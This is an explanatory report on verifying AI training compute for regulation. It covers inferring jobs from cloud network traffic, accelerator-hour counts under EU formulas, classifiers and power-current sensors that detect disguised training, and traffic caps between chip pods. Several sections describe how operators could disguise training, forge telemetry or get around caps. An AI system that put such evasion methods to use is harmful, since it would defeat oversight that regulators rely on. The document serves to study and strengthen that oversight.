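Cloud companies have a practical reason to infer what their customers are running. If a training job slows down or fails, the customer expects the company to find out why, usually without looking at the code.

Training traffic is well suited to this kind of estimation because it repeats. *TopoOpt* (2022), a study of network design for AI training, examined traces from hundreds of jobs at Meta and found that the pattern of traffic between servers stayed the same from step to step throughout each job. A provider can therefore measure a few steps carefully and use them to interpret the rest.

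In 2025, engineers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong described a system that reconstructs jobs from flow records. Each record lists a transfer's two endpoints, time and size, but not which customer's model the transfer belongs to or what it is for.

The system first groups the chips into jobs. Two chips that exchange data must be working on the same job, so the system links every pair that communicates and groups linked chips into clusters. The records don't include traffic inside a server, so each job is split into several clusters. In the 16,384-chip example, the first chips of all the servers would form one cluster, the second chips another, and so on, for eight clusters in total. The system then merges clusters that cover the same servers. On a platform with 2,880 chips, it found 19 jobs.

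Next, the system infers each connection's purpose from the sizes of its transfers. Pipeline transfers carry equal portions of a batch, so those between a given pair of chips are nearly all the same size. Gradient synchronization sends the model piece by piece, and the pieces vary in size. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, the system labeled every connection correctly from one minute of records.

Finally, the engineers found the steps using change-point detection, a statistical method that detects when a series of measurements starts to behave differently, such as when closely spaced transfers give way to a pause. Synchronization ends each step, so the end of its last transfer marks the boundary between steps. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent, or less than 20 milliseconds for a six-second step.

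This gives the provider the step period, the number of replicas and the bytes they exchange, which is much of what the calculation in the previous section needs. The Huawei engineers wanted to find slow machines and network faults, so they did not estimate the parameter count or total FLOPs.

### A second case at Alibaba

Alibaba Cloud has done something similar with coarser data, which makes it less likely that the results depend on peculiarities of one company's network. The company wanted to test for faults in the connections between the more than 40,000 chips on its training platform. Testing every possible connection would take too long, and the company couldn't find out from the software which ones a job used. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company inferred each job's layout from the traffic at the servers' network cards, measured once a second.

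Cards that serve the same part of the model in different replicas have similar traffic bursts, because the replicas do the same work on different data. The system converts each card's traffic into frequencies, which capture how regularly the bursts repeat, and groups similar cards together. It also applies rules based on how people set up training jobs: the groups should be about the same size, the total number of cards should divide evenly by that size, and no two cards in a group may belong to the same server.

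The number of cards in a group equals the number of replicas. For example, a job with 512 chips and groups of eight has eight replicas of 64 chips each. The system works out the order of the pipeline by comparing the timing of bursts, since chips with earlier layers show the same burst sooner than chips with later ones.

Liu and colleagues support the method mainly by showing that it is useful. The inferred layouts let them cut the list of connections to test by more than 95 percent. In six months the system found 4,816 network failures, with a precision of 98.2 percent (few false alarms) and a recall of 99.3 percent (few misses). If it had often got the layout wrong, it would have left out connections that the jobs were using and missed more failures. This is good indirect evidence, but it comes from customers who had no reason to hide anything and mostly used standard layouts.

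The once-a-second measurements are also relevant to the earlier question of what providers can realistically record. Liu and colleagues measured peaks of only 15 gigabits per second, although the true peaks were close to the full speed of the links, because each reading averages a short burst with the quiet around it. But each reading still gives the right number of bytes for that second, and this total matters more for estimating the parameter count than the shape of the burst. The harder part is removing pipeline traffic from the same second.

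### The missing test

No published study appears to estimate a large model's parameter count from the traffic of its training run. Existing calculations instead derive the traffic from a known model. Avesani and colleagues do this for a specified model and training configuration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does it for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model and arrives at 131 gigabytes per second for each replica of 128 chips, or two bytes per parameter per step. The previous section's calculation for the same run gave about three times that volume because it assumed larger gradients and counted the updated parameters that the chips send back.

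Anyone who already knows the model can easily resolve such differences, but a provider that starts from the traffic has to choose between the two assumptions, and that choice would change its estimate of the model's size by a factor of three.

A proper test wouldn't be hard to set up. A cloud company could take several dozen past jobs with known parameter counts and a range of layouts, give the flow records to a team that knew nothing else about the jobs, and compare the team's estimates with the true values. Alibaba would be well placed to do this because it also trains the Qwen models and knows their sizes. Until someone runs such a test, the case for estimating size from traffic rests on two sets of results that nobody has combined: byte counts have closely matched model size in small experiments, and cloud companies have picked out the synchronization traffic in large ones.

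The case for estimating total compute is weaker, because none of these systems measured the batch size or the utilization.

### The confidentiality objection

If the method works, it also exposes information that developers want to keep private. Dai et al. and Shuvo et al. both present their methods as attacks and treat the model's design as worth stealing. Size is also sensitive. Nikolić (2026) notes in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* that developers often withhold the parameter counts of the most widely used models, although people rely on size to judge a model's capabilities and costs. A competitor that knew a model's size could better estimate what it costs to run and how far its owner could cut prices.

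Outsiders can already learn something about a model's size. Nikolić estimates a lower bound from how well a model continues famous texts, such as classic novels and scripture, which requires no more than ordinary access to the finished product. But this method gives only a minimum, and only after the developer has released the model. A cloud provider could estimate the model's size within days of the start of training, long before competitors know the model exists.

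Ordinary privacy commitments may not prevent this, because a contract that protects only code and data does not cover network records. Alibaba does not change the networking software inside its customers' containers (the packages in which they run their code), partly for privacy reasons, according to Liu and colleagues. They instead inferred the layout of the jobs from outside the containers. This benefited the customers, but the same records would also help someone estimate the size of their models.

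The objection affects whether governments would adopt such a system. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which presents a classifier for spotting training runs, argues that governments and regulators are more likely to adopt monitoring if it preserves the privacy of those who obey the law.

The most practical reply is that the verifier doesn't have to pass on everything it works out. It could tell the regulator only whether a run has crossed the threshold, or give a broad range. For the Llama run, it might report "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP" and leave out the parameter count. This would lose little useful information, because the provider's estimate of the total was only approximate. It would also limit the damage if someone leaked the regulator's files.

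A yes-or-no answer can catch a developer that should have notified the European Commission and didn't. But it can't reveal that a developer that did notify reported only a tenth of its real total, which is the kind of discrepancy Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to look for. A narrow enough range would help, though a narrower range also gives away more.

A limited answer also does not protect the developer from whoever does the calculation. Google and Amazon both rent chips to AI developers and build their own models, so a developer might worry more about its cloud provider than about the regulator. An appointed verifier would be a better choice, but it would still hold the detailed records.

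*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to reduce that risk for a related problem. In its design, a device captures the traffic that enters and leaves a data center, records the time, and computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator can later show that its declared jobs match the hashed traffic. The design is schematic and covers traffic at the edge of the data center, not between the chips, but the same idea could apply to flow records. The provider would keep the records and the verifier only their hashes, and nobody would open the records unless there was a dispute.

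Flow records are also less intrusive than some alternatives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes network taps that would log random samples of the data itself as it enters or leaves the AI chips. Developers have much more to lose from samples of their data than from a list of transfer sizes and times.

A verifier could avoid much of the problem by calculating total training compute from the speed of the chips instead of estimating the parameter count. It would then not need to learn the number that developers most want to hide, but it would also have much less reason to look at the traffic.

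## The view that accelerator-hours should be counted instead

Several researchers who want regulators to be able to check training compute would count accelerator-hours rather than start with network traffic. Accelerator-hours are the number of AI chips a customer has rented multiplied by the hours it held them. A cloud provider already has both numbers in its billing records, along with the type of chip. To get the total computation, it multiplies the accelerator-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization. This total is as accurate as one that starts from bytes, because the parameter count cancels out of the traffic-based calculation.

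Heim and colleagues call this total the customer's compute budget. No single job can have used more than this, so the provider can also treat it as an upper limit on the training compute of each model the customer trained on those chips.

Billing records are also available now. Ansari rated twenty proposed ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale that ends at "speculative", and gave billing records and similar provider data the highest rating, "currently deployable". Chips that securely count their own operations would give better figures, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

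Erben and colleagues compared ways of measuring training compute for the EU and recommended the hardware-based method for regulation. That method is simple and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's architecture or the size of its dataset. It also works for any training technique. With a mixture-of-experts model, for example, someone who worked out the parameter count from network traffic would still need to know how many of those parameters each token uses. Accelerator-hours reflect this because the chips compute only with the parameters in use.

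### Two ways to estimate training compute

Researchers estimated training compute from chip time for years before anyone proposed using chip time in regulation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two methods for estimating training compute.

The first method is to count operations. Epoch AI calculates the number of operations per token in the forward pass from the architecture, multiplies by three to include the backward pass, and multiplies again by the number of training tokens. Its example is the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer architecture used by nearly all current language models. The forward pass takes 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token, and the paper reports 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. This calculation uses the batch size, which the paper gives but a cloud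 provider would not know.

The second method uses hardware time. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image-generating model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). It did not report the number format or the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a utilization of 30 percent:

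2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI now gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization for large training runs. At 50 percent, the ImageGPT estimate would rise to 1.35 × 10^22. An unreported number format can affect an estimate more than the choice of utilization. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix circuits. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

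Because hardware estimates usually depend on such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware estimates because they have regulators in mind. Epoch AI works largely from what developers have chosen to publish, whereas a regulator may need to check a developer that has something to hide. A cloud provider can confirm the number of chips and the hours they were used, but not the number of parameters or tokens.

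### The EU's formulas

EU guidance lets developers use either method. In an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the hardware-based formula as:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, not the number of parameters. L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the developer uses several types of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

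The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts the approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the same formula as 6 × N × B × steps, since batch size times steps gives the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues compared it with a more detailed count for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, including the part of training that used very long texts. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

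A developer may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. It must also document its assumptions and uncertainty. The Commission wrote this margin for developers, who can measure their own utilization, but a cloud provider could often stay within it too. If the provider assumes 40 percent utilization, its estimate will be within the margin for any true utilization between 28 and 52 percent. That covers Epoch AI's typical range, but not all of the 20 to 60 percent range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. At a true utilization of 20 percent, the estimate would be twice the real total.

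One of the Commission's own estimates depends heavily on the assumed utilization. For a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent, the same hours would give about 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission also allows developers to leave out operations that only repeat earlier ones to save memory. A developer that measures utilization with the chips' activity counters would count these operations. If it recomputed the whole forward pass, its total would be a third higher than without them.

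The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the version of 18 July 2025 as the latest. The Commission has said it may amend or withdraw the guidelines as it gains experience.

### Thresholds in H100-hours

The hardware-based formula can also convert a legal threshold into chip time:

H100-hours = threshold ÷ (peak speed × U × 3,600)

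The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. An H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second, so 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization takes about 7 million H100-hours, and 10^26 takes about 70 million. The table shows how these figures change with utilization. Its last two columns show how long the 16,384 chips in the earlier example would take to reach each threshold if they all trained one model continuously.

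| Utilization | H100-hours for 10^25 FLOP (EU) | H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP (California) | Days to 10^25 on 16,384 chips | Days to 10^26 on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 9.4 million | 94 million | 24 | 238 |
| 40 percent | 7.0 million | 70 million | 18 | 179 |
| 50 percent | 5.6 million | 56 million | 14 | 143 |
| 100 percent (theoretical limit) | 2.8 million | 28 million | 7 | 71 |

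A provider can use the bottom row to rule customers out. A customer that has used fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have reached the EU threshold on those chips with 16-bit arithmetic, however good its software. Between 2.8 and 9.4 million hours, whether it could have reached the threshold depends on its utilization. A customer with more than 9.4 million hours has probably crossed it if all of them went to one model.

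These figures apply only to the H100. The Commission uses a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second for the A100, Nvidia's previous main training chip. At 40 percent utilization, 10^25 FLOP would take about 23 million A100-hours. A provider that added up hours without regard to chip type could be wrong by more than a factor of three. Billing records list the hardware, which prevents this error.

Accelerator-hour counts do not show the number format. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A customer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore reach a threshold in half the hours shown in the table. When a chip runs jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, which may overestimate the total but is unlikely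 to miss a large run. A provider could apply the same rule whenever it doesn't know the format. The sixty-day lease in the example comes to 23.6 million H100-hours. In 8-bit arithmetic, that would be enough for 10^26 FLOP only at a utilization of about 60 percent or more.

### A running total for each customer

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute. As Ansari describes the proposal, providers would also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. They would not look at the customer's code or data.

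If a provider set warnings at a quarter, half and all of each threshold and assumed 40 percent utilization, a customer using all 16,384 H100s would trigger the three EU warnings on days 5, 9 and 18. The customer would reach a quarter of California's threshold on day 45 and about a third by the end of the lease.

A warning would give the provider a reason to ask what the customer was training. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare the purpose of large jobs, and that providers check these declarations against observed activity and follow up on doubtful cases. They expect few customers at any one provider to have enough chips to train a leading model, so the provider would have few such conversations.

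For reserved chips, the provider can do the calculation before training starts. A contract for 16,384 H100s over sixty days covers more than three times the hours needed to reach the EU threshold at 40 percent utilization. This fits the timing Erben and colleagues recommend for developers' own notifications, which developers would send when they commit resources to a training run, up to two weeks before it begins. The provider can't estimate compute from traffic that early because there is no traffic until the chips are running.

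A customer can keep a running total from raising a warning by training part of a model with one provider and the rest with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. Someone who rents 16,384 H100s for a week at 40 percent utilization stays below every threshold, but computes fast enough to cross the EU's within three weeks. The provider would then have reason to ask where the rest of the training will take place. Adding up the hours across providers would require them to share records, and Ansari regards coordination between providers as the main difficulty in checking customers' identities also.

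Erben and colleagues suggest inferring accelerator-hours from electricity use when developers own their data centers and so receive no bill for chip time. Epoch AI's documentation estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and, for 2025, by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. For an H100, rated at 700 watts, that gives about 1.4 kilowatts, so seven million H100-hours would use close to 10 gigawatt-hours. The conversion assumes the chips run at full power. If they draw less, the same electricity represents more hours.

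### One model, several or none

The main objection to counting accelerator-hours is that the bill doesn't show whether a customer trained one model or several. Heim and colleagues point out that the chips may also have been running a finished model to answer users' requests.

How a customer uses the chips can decide whether it has legal duties. At 40 percent utilization, the sixty-day lease provides 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU threshold if it all goes into one model. If the customer divides the chips into four groups of 4,096 and trains a different model on each, every model receives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the threshold. If it uses the chips only to serve an existing model, it may not have trained anything.

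Supporters of counting hours can reply that network traffic separates these cases without an estimate of the parameter count. Heim and colleagues note that the source, destination and timing of transfers can show which servers are working on the same job. The Huawei Cloud system described in the previous section already groups chips in this way. If the customer had divided its chips among four models, the provider would find four groups that synchronize gradients internally but not with one another. It could then multiply the number of chips in each group by the hours they spent synchronizing, which gives 5.9 million H100-hours per model. The provider doesn't need to know the number of bytes per gradient, because it isn't converting traffic volume into parameters.

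Chips that serve a model to users don't synchronize gradients, and they exchange data with those users all day, whereas Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to have little contact with the internet.

When runs follow one another on the same chips, the provider can compare the bytes per step before and after each pause, again without knowing N. If the volume has changed, the customer has changed either the model or how it splits the work. If it hasn't, the provider would have to ask whether the pause was only a restart.

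Even when the provider uses traffic to separate the jobs correctly, it still has to assume a utilization. Across the typical range of 30 to 50 percent, each of the four models in the example could have received between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider can't be certain that all four stayed below the EU threshold.

The reply also depends on a sharper distinction between training and serving than EU guidance makes. When a developer trains on synthetic data that it hasn't made public, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate the data, including any samples the developer discarded. A model generating this data runs only forward passes, as it would when serving users, so its chips don't synchronize gradients. A provider that counted only synchronized hours would miss this computation. It could instead give the regulator two figures, the hours in the largest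 synchronized group and the total hours billed, and the customer would have to explain the difference.

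## The views that traffic should be classified, capped or recorded rather than used to measure

Estimates from traffic and from accelerator-hours both rely on assumptions about how developers normally train models, such as the number of bytes per parameter or the utilization. These assumptions are reasonable for a developer that only wants to train quickly and cheaply. A developer that wants its training run to look smaller than it is may choose other settings, which the provider can't see.

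Some researchers think a verifier should replace measurement with a method that is harder to cheat. It could classify the work, checking only whether the chips are training a model. It could cap the traffic between groups of chips, so that a large training run would take too long to be worthwhile. Or it could record the contents of the traffic in a form the operator can't later change, and re-run parts of the work to check what the operator declared.

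How well these approaches work depends on what the monitored party controls. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only its own programs, from a hardware operator, who runs the data center and controls all its software, including the software that reports to the regulator. A customer on bare-metal servers falls between the two because it controls the operating system but not the network.

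In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart plan for a harder case, in which a government that has signed a treaty secretly helps to break it. Such a government can hire very good engineers and tolerate a lot of waste. In one of their examples, hiding a training run doubles the time it takes, and they think a government might well accept that.

### Classifying the work

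Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to decide whether a chip is training a model. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power draw, temperature, how busy the chip is and how much data moves between the chip and the rest of its server. Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain no code, training data or model weights. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of 400 decision trees that each classify a recording through a series of simple tests.

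The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a data-center chip two generations newer than the A100. In 867 of these runs the chips were training models, and the researchers had disguised 421 of those. In the other 537 runs, the chips were running finished models or doing unrelated work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

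The classifier made no errors on ordinary runs when its training data included the same kind of chip. An early version averaged 97.6 percent accuracy on ordinary workloads of a type it had never seen. Accuracy across the whole collection, including disguised runs, was 98.2 percent. The classifier mistook about 3 percent of the recordings of other work for training, so a provider that checked 1,000 chips doing other work, using one 30-second recording from each, could expect about 30 false alarms. The provider could reduce that number by requiring more confidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

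Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, each time looking for ways to fool the current classifier and then retraining it on the results. Early versions missed some disguises completely, but retrained ones caught every disguise they had been trained on. A regulator would care more about new disguises, since a developer with something to hide won't supply examples. When the researchers left one family at a time out of the training data, the classifier averaged 95.2 percent on the missing family. The average falls to 92.2 percent when it includes disguises that the researchers designed by studying the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of those.

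The classifier did best on disguised runs that used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6 percent of them. This is encouraging because a run that crosses a legal threshold needs thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight.

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect that defenders will keep the advantage. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model, because of the backward pass. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time, or train less, but it can't update the model without using that energy.

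These results assume that the readings are genuine. An operator that controls the software could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before they leave the server, and a way to confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. A cloud provider that runs the operating system itself could do without some of these protections. Until such chips exist, the classifier is of little use against a developer that owns its data center.

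### Measuring the current from outside

One way around the problem is to use a sensor that the operator doesn't control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe measures changes in the current, which they sampled ten million times a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of training runs that they had disguised as inference (running a finished model). The ordinary workloads covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

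The detector classified workloads as training, inference or non-AI. It was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common answer. With the sampling rate reduced to about 38,000 readings a second, it still scored 95 percent, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises. The table compares their results with those from the telemetry study.

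| | Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Supply current (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine kinds of Nvidia chip, up to eight chips at once | One H200 |
| Length of each recording | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2 percent, disguised runs included | 97 percent, ordinary runs only |
| Disguises missing from the training data | 95.2 percent on average, or 92.2 percent with those designed by studying the classifier | At least 99 percent for three disguises, 48 to 88 percent for the fourth |
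| Can the operator forge the readings? | Yes, unless the chip protects them | Not from software |

The telemetry classifier's overall accuracy was 98.2 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp give that figure as its average on unseen disguises, which makes the classifier look better than it was.

An additional rule raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 percent, but the researchers wrote it specifically to catch that disguise, so the figure doesn't show how well the detector would do against a new one. The inference recordings are also unusually simple, because the models in them were only reading text, while models that serve users spend much of their time writing it. A verifier also needs physical access to the power cables, and probably someone on site to make sure nobody tampers with the probe.

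The disguises also reduced the rate of training by 28 to 69 percent for the four models whose slowdowns Gargiulo and Kulp list, so the same run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Scher and Thiergart thought a government might accept a factor of two, which is well within that range. The slowdown would therefore deter a company racing its competitors more than it would deter a determined state. The detection rates are better evidence for classification than the slowdowns are. A training run lasts for weeks, so a verifier could record it thousands of times, and a job that looked like training in half of its recordings would stand out clearly from a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. This would fail if the misses were concentrated in certain models, and the wide range for the fourth disguise suggests that they might be.

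Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that a classifier trained only on the verifier's own workloads would work against another government, because the other country might use different software, different model designs or even its own chips. They proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they could watch known jobs run and record their power use and traffic. The verifier would later check whether the chips' activity still matched one of the approved jobs. To disguise a different job, an operator would have to make it closely resemble a particular approved one, which is harder than making it look roughly like inference. However, the inspectors would see secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country.

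Neither of the 2026 classifiers used traffic between servers. The Huawei Cloud system does, but its engineers tested it on jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. No published study seems to have tested a traffic classifier against disguised training on a large cluster.

For a compute threshold, a classifier is most useful alongside a count of accelerator-hours. If it showed that the chips in the sixty-day lease had spent half their time serving users, the provider could count 11.8 million H100-hours of training instead of 23.6 million. At 40 percent utilization, that lowers the upper limit on training compute from 3.4 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Misclassifying 3 percent of the hours would add little error compared with the uncertainty in utilization. Rahman and Tajdari also point out that proposals to catch developers who split training among several providers depend on classification,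 because each provider has to recognize its own part of the run as training before anyone can add the parts together.

### Capping the traffic

A verifier could instead make large training runs impractical. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build chips into a "fixed set", a small group with fast links inside and no easy way to connect it to other groups. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in data centers. They would divide the chips into groups called pods and link the pods through network equipment that lets very little data through.

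The idea works because training needs far more traffic between pods than inference does. Training replicas have to synchronize gradients in every step, while a pod that serves users only has to receive their text and send back answers.

Scher and Thiergart compared training and inference traffic for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, with one replica in each pod of 128 chips. They had estimated the training traffic at 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, they scaled up Meta's published figure of 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips to 40,000 tokens per second for a pod. Each token takes at most 17 bits, so the pod needs about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less than for training.

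Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, so Scher and Thiergart then assumed that a developer could reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. They wanted the cap to slow even that kind of training by a factor of 100, so they chose a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, which is still more than the pod needs for serving text.

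A developer might try to get around the cap by splitting one very large model across the pods, which would then exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart worked through an example with 128 pods and found that the cap would let through 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the developer compressed the data 100-fold. Meta processed about 2.6 million tokens per second when it trained Llama, which is about 2,000 times the compressed rate.

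The cap does not stop training inside a single pod, but a pod is too small for this to matter much for the EU threshold. With 16-bit arithmetic, 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, and two and a half years even at their theoretical peak speed. Faster chips would shorten these times, so a verifier would have to reduce pod size as chips improve.

The verifier has to make sure that the limiting equipment is in place and that the pods have no other way to communicate, but it doesn't need to know the model's size, the number of bytes per gradient or the utilization. Scher and Thiergart would check the equipment and the pods with inspections and security cameras, and perhaps use metal enclosures that block radio signals. The main inconvenience is loading a model into a pod, which would take about 75 days for Llama at the capped speed. They suggest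 a physical switch that briefly allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours.

### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) have since tested the idea on real hardware. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, they connected two servers, each with two A100 chips, over an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Scher, whose proposal they were testing, supervised the project, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published the report. The researchers released their code, so others can repeat the test.

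A small program on each server read the network counters and passed them to a database every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mostly looked at averages over five minutes. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, though one of their charts shows about 1 gigabyte per second. When the servers answered text requests, traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 100,000 times less.

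The chosen limit was 1 megabyte per second. As an alarm, it detected both training runs and another that synchronized only once every 500 steps. As a hard cap, it would make training on this cluster too slow to be practical, since moving the same data would take at least 2,000 times as long.

The experiment also tested whether images and video would exceed the cap, a concern Scher and Thiergart had left open. Video generation stayed well below it because each clip takes so long to compute. Image generation came closer, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second when the servers received one request every two seconds. If traffic grows with the number of images, one request per second would exceed the cap. The peaks were also more than five times Scher and Thiergart's stricter cap of 125 kilobytes per second.

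### The traffic calculation in reverse

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimated the gap for a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, and they assumed that each replica sends and receives that amount in every step. With a ten-second step, this comes to about 260 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. For inference, they assumed 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 megabytes per second.

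Like Scher and Thiergart's figure for Llama, the training half of this estimate calculates traffic from a known parameter count, whereas a provider would have to infer the parameter count from the traffic. A provider that saw a replica send 1.34 terabytes per step would estimate 671 billion parameters if it assumed two bytes per parameter, 336 billion if it assumed four and 224 billion if it assumed six.

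An error of that size hardly matters for a cap. The estimated traffic for training is almost 200,000 times the traffic for inference, so a threefold error would still leave a factor of more than 60,000. The best argument for capping traffic rather than using it to measure is that a verifier can be badly wrong about the details and still set a limit that separates training from inference.

The inference half of the estimate is more of a problem. At 1.4 megabytes per second, a 72-chip pod serving DeepSeek-R1 would exceed the prototype's limit of 1 megabyte per second and would be at about 11 times Scher and Thiergart's cap. They based that cap on Meta's 2024 measurements, which work out to only about 300 tokens per second per chip. As chips and software get faster, a cap on a pod has to rise or it will start to block ordinary customers. Compressing the text would help, since Scher and Thiergart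 think a token could take less than one bit instead of 17, but a verifier would still have to keep reviewing the limit.

### Weaknesses of a cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge weaknesses in their prototype. The monitoring program runs on the operator's own servers, so the operator could easily make it report false numbers. It watches only the main network connection and the links inside each server. It takes a reading every 15 seconds and can miss short bursts, although a second alarm, for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, makes up for some of this. Four older chips running two small models also don't represent a large data center well, since a single copy of a model there may be spread over many servers. A hard cap in separate network equipment would avoid false reports and slow readings, but nobody has tested one on a cluster of realistic size.

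A more basic weakness is that some kinds of training need little communication between pods. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and learning from the results, and most of the computation goes into the attempts, which look like inference. Methods that update only a small share of the parameters also exchange much less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either kind of training. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data: a developer might use most of its compute to generate text and only a little to train on it. EU guidance counts some of that computation toward the threshold, but a cap would not limit it.

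A cap is also a better fit for a treaty that bans large training runs than for current law. The EU and California allow developers to train models above their thresholds if they meet certain duties, so a provider that capped every customer's traffic would block legal training runs.

It could still offer a cap to customers who say they are only serving users. Suppose the customer with 16,384 chips agrees to a cap on 12,288 of them, divided into 96 pods. Only the other 4,096 could then work together on a large run, and at 40 percent utilization they could perform 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP in sixty days. The customer would have good evidence that it had stayed below the EU threshold, without revealing the size of any model. The evidence would be weaker at 50 percent utilization, because the same chips could slightly exceed the threshold.

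### Recording the traffic

People who favor recording think that knowing the total FLOP isn't enough to tell whether a developer has followed the rules. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues give the example of an agreement under which developers must test whether a powerful model would make it easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The total FLOP might show that a model is large enough for the rule to apply, but neither it nor the share of chip time spent on training would show whether the developer ran the tests, or whether it tested the same model that it later released.

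This argument is stronger for future treaties than for current laws, because a regulator in the EU or California needs to know the total training compute to tell whether a developer should have come forward. Once a model is covered, the regulator has to find out whether the developer evaluated it and reduced the risks, and the total doesn't help with that.

To check such things, a verifier needs to know what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues propose network taps for this purpose, which log samples of the data that the chips exchange. The operator declares what it ran, including the model, the data and the code. The verifier then picks short segments at random, reruns them on chips it trusts and compares the results with the recorded traffic. If the operator accurately declared a training run's model and batch size, a repeated step should produce nearly the same gradients.

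A check like this would also solve the problem of the missing batch size. The verifier would get N, B and the number of steps from the declaration and use the repeated segments to test whether they were true. It could then calculate 6 × N × B × steps without assuming a utilization. It would still have to check that the chips had done no other work in the same period, and Baker and colleagues would do this by comparing the declared jobs with the chips' total capacity.

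### Keeping the data with the operator

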